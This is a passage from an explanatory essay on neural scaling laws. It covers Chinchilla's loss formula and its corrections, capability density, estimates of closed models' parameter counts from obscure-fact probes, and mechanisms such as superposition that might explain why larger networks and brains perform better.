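The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is usually called the Chinchilla formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. Nobody can always predict the next word, because many sentences could continue in several ways.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
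- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The published coefficients are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The exponent of 0.34 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.076, because it applies only to the part of the loss that more parameters can remove. The earlier formula has no *E*, so its exponent applies to the whole loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out *E* makes the exponents far too low and the fit much worse.

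The team tested its conclusion against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that nothing can remove | 1.69 | 1.69 |
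| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss slightly, but its extra training text lowers it by more. Its advantage does not come from extra compute. Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6*ND* rule, but training Gopher on 17% more tokens would lower its predicted loss only to 1.98.

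As expected, Chinchilla predicted text more accurately than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, though some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison involved only two large models and was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text. But the smaller experiments had already pointed to the same result.

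For a given amount of compute, the largest network is therefore not always the best, even among networks of the same design. We can tell little about how good a network is from its parameter count unless we also know how much text it was trained on.

### Corrections to the formula

The published coefficients were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs. They fitted the formula again and got

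*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the program that made the original fit had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had added to the error. The original margins of error were also implausibly narrow, since justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

With the new coefficients, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla, the smaller network, still has the lower loss, but the gap is less than half as large as with the original coefficients. The original coefficients also implied that no network trained on only 300 billion tokens could beat Chinchilla, however large it was. But with the new ones, a network of roughly 2 trillion parameters trained on that many tokens could match it.

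The correction also removed an inconsistency between DeepMind's methods. The original coefficients implied that training on about 70 tokens per parameter made the best use of compute, but DeepMind's other methods had given about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. The new coefficients also give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous, with differences of up to 15%. The ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

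That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run once trained. A developer who cares about running costs may therefore prefer to train a smaller network on more text than the ratio recommends.

More recent work questions the formula itself. Adding the loss from limited size to the loss from limited data assumes that the two do not affect each other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they do, and that the formula is off by several percent for networks with very many or very few tokens per parameter. They proposed

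*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

which is the Chinchilla formula when *k* is 1. On their own training runs, the change cut the average error in predicting the largest networks from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another team's runs, it cut the corresponding error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of formula matters most for long extrapolations. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas can differ a hundredfold in the best number of tokens per parameter.

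Researchers also disagree about how general the exponents are. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents for parameters and data are both close to 1/3, and that only the coefficients *A* and *B* depend on the network's design and the data. If so, ten times the compute, divided optimally between network size and training text, would remove about a third of the avoidable loss. But *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to networks trained on Cosmopedia, a different collection of text, and found exponents of 0.47 for parameters and 0.87 for data. A law fitted to one dataset may therefore give inaccurate predictions for another.

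A fair comparison of sizes also requires good settings, such as the learning rate, at every size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different combinations of settings on networks with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They got an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations at each size, but could see none with only 4. Small networks were harder to tune, so careless tuning can make them look worse than they are and exaggerate the benefit of size.

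### When there is not enough text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. By one of DeepMind's estimates, a network of 1 trillion parameters would train best on about 21 trillion tokens, and one of 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. A developer without that much text can repeat what is available or have a model write more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adapts the formula by counting each repeated or generated token as a fraction of a new one.

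A larger network can even do worse when its training text is repeated, because it starts to memorise the examples instead of learning patterns that also hold for new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore adds a loss from memorisation that rises with the number of parameters and falls with the number of different examples. Developers can partly prevent memorisation with stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* reports that when text was limited, weight decay worked best at 30 times its usual strength, and loss then fell steadily again as the network grew.

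### Diminishing returns

The table shows what the published coefficients predict if text is unlimited and only the number of parameters changes.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.46 | |
| 1 billion | 2.04 | 17% |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 1.72 | 2% |

Each row has ten times as many parameters as the one before, but the improvement shrinks by about half each time. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the largest network used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters.

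Whether further growth is still worthwhile depends on how much a small fall in loss improves a model. Each step in the table removes 54% of the remaining loss caused by limited size, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that getting slightly closer to the minimum could improve quality a lot. For example, Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, although its predicted loss was only 3% lower.

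Developers have kept increasing training compute to get these gains. The Italian magazine Internazionale gives an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is more than 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018 and about 1,700 times the figure the 6*ND* rule gives for Chinchilla. OpenAI does not publish the details, and the estimate includes later stages of training that improve skills such as programming. Scaling laws for predicting text do not cover those stages.

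### From loss to ability

The same fall in loss can raise scores a lot on one test and not at all on another. Chinchilla scored 10.7 points higher than Gopher on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, but the two tied at 81.8% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Even within MMLU, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in 4 of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. As loss fell, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell irregularly in one team's results but followed a smooth curve in another's.

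Apple researchers were more successful when they kept the design, the data and the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with networks of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and predicted the share of correct answers *Q* directly from compute:

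−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

They fitted *A* and α separately for each test, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. For networks trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points across 12 tests. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

These results come from much more uniform experiments, so they are compatible with the failures that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. In each fit, the Apple team also left out any network that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their method can therefore predict how an ability improves once it has appeared, but is much less useful for predicting when a new ability will appear.

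The average loss may hide part of the pattern because it combines easy and hard tokens from many subjects. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that uses the losses on individual tokens and predicted scores on 66 tasks 44% better than formulas based on the average loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 networks and found that larger training budgets narrowed the gaps between academic subjects, but not consistently those between regional varieties of English.

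Loss is a better guide to ability when networks learned from the same text. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that such networks have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size or design. When networks learned from different text, the one with the lower loss can still be worse at a task.

### Networks compared with animals

This evidence about size is much stronger than the evidence from animals, because a developer can change a network's size and nothing else. Separately trained networks also have no common ancestor to explain their similarities, and no bodies that get heavier as the networks get larger. They can all take the same test. Chance has little effect on the results, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining a network from a different random start changes its loss by only about 0.02.

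If developers always train larger networks on more text, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* shows that this can badly distort estimates. For networks trained on Wikipedia, the fitted value of *A* was 4.26 million when size and text increased together and 239 when they varied separately. Biologists have the same problem with neuron number and body mass, but they cannot vary the two separately.

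Researchers who compare species also know much less than AI developers about what their subjects have learned. A developer can count the tokens a network was trained on, but nobody has a comparable measure of an animal's experience, or of how much evolution has built into its brain before birth. The African grey parrots that did badly on the cylinder task, for example, were only about a year old. If the balance between size and training matters as much for brains as it did for Gopher and Chinchilla, comparing species by neuron number alone leaves out an important factor.

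Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, speculates about what that balance would mean for human evolution. If the best amount of training data grows in proportion to size, training compute grows with the square of size. Gros supposes that an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train and concludes that one twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. A person with such a brain might lag behind other people for decades, so brains that large would have been unlikely to evolve.

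The calculation probably exaggerates the delay. Compute is the total number of operations a network performs, and a brain with twice as many synapses working in parallel would also perform about twice as many operations each year. Only the amount of experience would have to double, which gives 30 years. Even that figure is right only if brains need extra experience at the same rate as transformers, which no experiment has measured.

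## When a smaller model outperforms a larger one

The scaling laws describe networks that share a design and a source of training text. Commercial models differ in design, training text and age, so parameter count is a much weaker guide to which is better. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024 with 70 billion parameters, scored higher on a wide range of tests than the original GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion. Citing such cases, Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the best models had begun to shrink.

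### The fall in model size in 2023 and 2024

In under five years, OpenAI's largest models grew about 15,000-fold, from GPT-1's 117 million parameters to GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. If the trend had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

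Neither company had published its model's size, so Erdil estimated the sizes from speed and price. A larger model needs more computation for each token, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55 at most | $30 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimated) |
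| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimated) |

Epoch AI also modelled how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on current chips. It found that a model would have to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably at GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil warned that the resulting estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Claude figure is even less certain because it depends on a guess about how much Anthropic charges above its costs. The GPT-4 size used as the starting point, 1.8 trillion parameters, is unofficial, and The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* also gives it only as a reported figure.

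Erdil's main explanation was that companies had to answer far more questions after ChatGPT's release than they had planned for, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers had also begun to apply the Chinchilla result, which favours training smaller networks on more text. Models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which made speed more valuable. Companies were also using compute to generate better training text, which improves a model without making it larger.

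He did not expect the shrinking to last. Developers could switch to the Chinchilla recipe only once, and he thought demand would grow more slowly afterward. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

The shrinking seems to have stopped. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.6 would have 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*. The 80% forecast is harder to check, because most leading companies keep sizes secret and outside estimates for their 2025 models are too rough to show whether they are above or below 1.8 trillion. The forecast of slow growth runs until 2028 and looks right so far. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows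 as "small" models scale up* (2026) reports that the consultancy Omdia estimates growth in the largest models at only about 5% a year since 2021. That average hides both the jump to GPT-4 and the fall after it.

### What developers use instead of size

The simplest substitute for a larger network is more training text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Densing Law of LLMs* that Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a network with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens should reach the same loss as one with about 630 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the smaller network would take slightly more compute (6.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 5.3 × 10²⁴), but running it would take about a ninth as much. Developers call training a small network on this much text overtraining.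 The formula is less reliable at such high ratios of text to size, so the 630 billion is a rough figure.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. The teacher can write the student's training text. A developer with access to the teacher's internal values can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been reasonable, not just the one that came next, so the student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text.

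Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, these models are poor evidence that size is unnecessary, because someone had to train the larger models first. Distillation also doesn't always produce an efficient model. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed versions of Llama and Gemma with the originals, and only Gemma 2 9B had more ability per parameter than the model it came from. They suspected that developers hadn't trained the others long enough.

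In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A developer can keep improving a model this way on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, without adding parameters. Reinforcement learning is one kind of post-training, which is all the training after the model learns to predict text. Because post-training differs so much between companies, two models of the same size can behave very differently even if they learned from similar text.

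A model can also do more computation per answer by writing out intermediate steps first. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens does about as much computation as one with 700 billion that writes 1,000. Erdil expected smaller models to do better on a tight budget and larger ones to gain more as the budget rises, because small models may lose coherence over long stretches of reasoning or miss patterns that hard problems require. He still guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, given time to reason, would beat models with 100 trillion, mainly because of cost. He estimated that a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost around $3,000 per million output tokens, which he thought was getting close to the cost of hiring a person.

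### Total and active parameters

Many recent models have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward layers consist of many blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. A model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters needs enough memory for all 600 billion but does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion. In an ordinary, or dense, model, the two counts are equal.

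A model's active parameter count better predicts the cost of training and running it, but its total count seems to better predict how many facts it can recall. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tested models on obscure facts for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 comes in a dense version with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion, of which about 4 billion are active. The dense version scored 47.0% and the mixture-of-experts version 45.2%, although the dense version has about eight times as many active parameters. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%.

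That gap exaggerates the difference. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the first version of Li's analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and noticed that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. A predictor that varies so little cannot explain much. When they compared the typical error in predicting a model's size instead, active parameters did only 13% worse. They still accepted Li's conclusion, because other comparisons also showed that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters knows about as much as a dense model of that size.

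### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly these improvements add up. They defined a model's capability density as

ρ = *N*ₑ ÷ *N*

where *N* is its actual number of parameters and *N*ₑ is the number that a reference model would need to do equally well. A model with 9 billion parameters and a density of 3 does as well as a reference model with 27 billion.

To find *N*ₑ, the researchers trained small reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and fitted a formula for their loss on test answers. They then used better-trained models to fit a curve from loss to test score. To evaluate a model, they used the curve to convert its score back to a loss, then used the formula to calculate the size a reference model would need to reach that loss if it had trained on 1 trillion tokens.

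They applied this to 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models from 2024 reached about 3. The highest density to date followed

ln ρ = 0.0073*t* + *B*

where *t* is the time in days and *B* is a constant. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The later journal version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is an elevenfold gain each year. It can hardly continue for long, since after four years a model with 75 million parameters would match one that now needs a trillion.

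Benjamin and Lawrence asked why the law concerns parameters rather than compute. Developers may simply have spent more and more compute on training small models, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. In the Chinchilla example, the 70-billion-parameter network would count as nine times as dense as the 630-billion-parameter one, though both have the same design and took a similar amount of compute to train.

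Another weakness is that the densities depend on a long extrapolation, since an effective size of 27 billion is more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some developers may have trained on the test questions or very similar material, which would make newer models look denser than they are. And because Xiao and colleagues fitted the trend to the record holders, it does not describe the typical model. Benjamin and Lawrence also accuse them of using statistical tricks to make the result look more significant, but don't explain which tricks.

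These objections cast more doubt on the exact rate than on the direction. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open models of the same size. Newer small models do score higher on such tests, though part of the gain may come from preparation for the tests.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li designed his questions to estimate the size of closed models, whose developers keep parameter counts secret. He reasoned that better design cannot reduce the space some knowledge takes up. A model that has learned multiplication can use the same parameters for any number of problems. But the founding year of a small town in Maine cannot be worked out from other facts, so a model has to store it. Researchers have estimated that networks can store between 1.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a billion parameters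 could hold 250 megabytes.

He wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (it is Canada). He gave them to open models of known size and fitted a line to the results. In the revised paper of July 2026, which uses 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the line is

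score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line backwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log₁₀ *N* = (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.67, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Li's first version, a few months earlier, had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and people shared that figure widely on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence found that much of it came from a scoring rule. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and wrote that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but his code replaced negative scores with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more when they lack the answer. The average score of the smallest rose from about −0.39 to 0.05, while that of the largest rose only from 0.51 to 0.57.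 This flattened the fitted line, so the same difference in score corresponded to a much larger difference in size.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They did not believe that number either and took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

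Li largely agreed. In a comment on their post, he wrote that he had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days with AI agents, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He listed other combinations of settings that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. His revised paper drops 89 of the questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that range may be too narrow, because very few open models with at least a trillion parameters were available to fix the upper end of the line.

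Refusals are another problem, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that can't answer. Without extended reasoning, four successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus were estimated at 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the fall to later versions refusing more often, not to smaller networks.

The same line gives a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. This supports the view that GPT-4o was smaller, but by a factor of 1.6 rather than the 9 that Epoch AI's estimates imply. Each parameter count could be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the scores are compatible with both ratios.

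### Whether knowledge tracks size more closely than skill

Li's method cannot give a reliable size for a single closed model, but the general pattern it finds may still be right. He compared his questions with four common tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), and GPQA Diamond. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that the logarithm of model size explains.

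| Test | Open models | Share explained by size | Li's questions, same models | Monthly rise in score at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | – | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 89% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 90% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 90% | 1.99 points |

Knowing a model's size narrows the spread of its likely scores by about 70% on Li's questions but only about 31% on GPQA Diamond. If neuron count and ability had a correlation of 0.7 among animals, knowing an animal's neuron count would narrow the spread of its likely ability by a similar amount, 29%.

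Part of Li's advantage comes from how he chose his questions. He assigned most of them to tiers by checking which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model had succeeded where a larger one failed. Scores on questions chosen this way are bound to track size. SimpleQA is better evidence because its questions were not chosen to fit Li's models. It also shows a close relation with size and almost no change over time, but that result comes from only ten models.

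The lack of change over time is the more convincing finding. If the densing law applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence ran several checks on the equivalent result in the first version, including allowing for differences between companies and model families, and it held each time. They objected only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues had not meant the law to cover recall of rare facts.

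Extra reasoning also helps less with facts than with mathematics. Across 30 pairs of models, each with one version that used extra reasoning and one that did not, reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points but did not help on the most obscure questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply one it never learned.

On average, an open model's size probably limits its capacity for facts more than its ability to solve problems. Individual models still depart from this pattern. Li's line, which estimates a model's size from its score, puts Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion.

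### Animals with equal counts and unequal abilities

The equivalent among animals would be two species with the same number of neurons in the cortex or pallium but different abilities. Crows and ostriches seem to be such a pair. Rhesus macaques and great green macaws, which score differently on the cylinder task, come close to being one.

A developer who knows how two language models were made can often trace such a difference to the training text, distillation or post-training. A crow might outperform an ostrich because it has more associative neurons, or because of its experience. A young animal that learns from its parents for years gets something like extra training data, and perhaps something like distillation. Separating the two explanations would be difficult, because researchers would have to raise both species with comparable experience and then test them on tasks that suit both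 bodies.

If the lesson about stored knowledge also applied to brains, neuron count would predict an animal's memory capacity better than its ability to solve new problems. The cylinder task and reports of new feeding techniques are poor tests of this because neither measures how much an animal has stored. A better test would be to teach species with equal neuron counts as many separate locations or pictures as they can retain, and see whether their limits are more alike than their scores on problem-solving tasks.

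## Why more neurons or parameters might help

The idea that ability depends on size in the same way in brains and networks would be much stronger if someone could name a mechanism that works in both. Scott Alexander asked what that mechanism might be in a 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten. A typical IQ question shows a pattern of shapes with one missing, and the person has a minute or less to work out what belongs there. The puzzle needs no stored facts, so why would 150 billion neurons be better than 100 billion?

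Alexander rejected several answers. A bigger brain might have a bigger region for matching patterns, but that doesn't explain why a bigger region would help. It might store more past patterns to compare with the new one, but a gifted beginner still does better than someone who has practised on thousands of these puzzles and so has stored far more of them. He also wondered whether people absorb deep, general patterns from something like *Paradise Lost*, but doubted that poetry has that much to do with puzzles.

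His best guess was that people have more concepts than neurons, so concepts must share neurons, and too much sharing makes the concepts hard to use. With more neurons, a person could search for the answer more accurately before losing track of the problem. A friend he consulted added that more neurons can represent more complicated functions, and that spare neurons speed up learning. Researchers have studied all three ideas in artificial networks, along with the possibility that larger networks learn rarer skills.

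### Finer approximation

A trained network is a function that turns an input, such as the text so far, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next token. Suppose the correct function is a smooth curve and the network can only approximate it with straight segments. Ten short segments follow the curve better than five long ones. Halving each segment's length cuts the gap between segment and curve to about a quarter, and the squared error to about a sixteenth.

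The more inputs a function has, the more patches it takes to add detail. With two inputs the function is a surface, and halving the width of the patches takes four times as many of them. With *d* inputs it takes 2^*d* times as many. Sharma and Kaplan derived a scaling law from this in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). If the number of patches grows in proportion to the number of parameters *N*, the loss falls as 1/*N*^(4/*d*). In their law, *d* is the number of independent ways in which the data vary, which is usually much smaller than the number of raw inputs.

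The law worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks whose inputs they controlled, but less well for language models. The exponent of 0.076 from OpenAI's early scaling law implies a *d* of about 53, but they measured at least 90, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. This mismatch does not refute their theory, which allows the exponent to exceed 4/*d* if the function is unusually simple. But because the theory sets only a minimum for the exponent, researchers can't use it to predict how much a larger language model will gain.

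*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens when training data are limited. A network has to estimate what lies between its training examples, and making it larger does not bring those examples closer together. If the data stay fixed while the network gets wider (more units in each layer), the loss approaches a floor, and the gap above that floor shrinks in proportion to 1/width, so doubling the width halves the gap.

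### Rarer skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a network learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as how to continue a sequence of numbers, starting with the most useful. A larger network has room for more skills, so it also learns less useful ones. If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), then the avoidable loss after learning *n* skills is proportional to 1/*n*^α. When α is 1, learning twice as many skills halves the avoidable loss.

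"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes networks trained on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network saw 100 zeros and ones and had to decide whether three specific positions held an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. As network size increased, the networks mastered individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The same process in language models would explain how loss can improve predictably while particular abilities appear suddenly.

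Real language models fit the theory less well. Their loss on most tokens falls gradually as they grow. That could be because most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues conceded it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that a small model seemed to predict in the same way, and checked whether the sizes of the groups followed the expected power law. The expected exponent was −1.08 and the measured one was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the test was too imprecise to be strong evidence for or against the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the theory predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

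Skill frequencies can't be the only cause of scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes small transformers that learned to predict random walks among about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. These data contain no power laws, yet the loss fell as a power law as the networks grew.

### Less interference between concepts

Alexander gives a small example of superposition, in which concepts share neurons, in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but 100 neurons form 4,950. But a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, including the pair that means "bread".

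To measure the interference, they treat each concept as a direction in a space with *m* dimensions. Up to *m* concepts can lie at right angles to each other and not interfere at all. If there are *n* concepts and *n* is larger than *m*, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

√( (*n* − *m*) ÷ (*m*(*n* − 1)) )

With six concepts in three dimensions, the largest overlap between any two concepts is at least 0.45, so even in the best arrangement, activating one concept raises or lowers each of the others by 45% as much. When concepts greatly outnumber the *m* dimensions, the square of this minimum overlap is close to 1/*m*, however many concepts there are, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves it.

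In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct data with as many as 10,240 features. When the networks stored all the features in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* whether or not the feature frequencies followed a power law. When they stored only the common features, the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred, much as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

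Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens, but it represents each one with at most a few thousand values (the model's width), so some of the representations must overlap. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/width, and the part of the loss due to model size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

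This evidence is stronger for one part of a language model than for the whole. Liu and colleagues measured overlap in the final step, which converts the model's internal values into token probabilities, and their small networks had no transformer layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, accepts their interpretation of that step but concludes that the measurements do not show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and Gore's later *Neural Scaling Universality* adds a separate mechanism for depth, in which each layer makes a similar, imperfect correction and the errors partly average out. They calculate that, in a network with the best shape, limited width adds twice as much to the loss as limited depth.

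Researchers also disagree about how much real networks mix concepts within single neurons. The standard example of mixing was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this neuron only detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative responses count separately. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning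 was too loose.

If Cammarata is right, his point weakens Alexander's guess more than it weakens Liu and colleagues' theory. Alexander's guess was that unrelated concepts are crowded into the same neurons, while the theory is about overlapping directions, which can exist even if most individual neurons are easy to interpret.

### Easier learning with spare parameters

Alexander's friend used the word "overcomplete" for a system with more components than it needs. Such a system can represent the same function in many ways, so learning is more likely to find one. As an invented example, suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting close to a useful pattern. The chance that at least one unit starts close is about 10% with 100 units, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

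This predicts that larger networks need fewer examples, and they do. The table shows how much text networks of different sizes need to reach a loss of 2.1, calculated with the corrected Chinchilla formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | about 370 billion |
| 20 billion | about 190 billion |
| 100 billion | about 84 billion |

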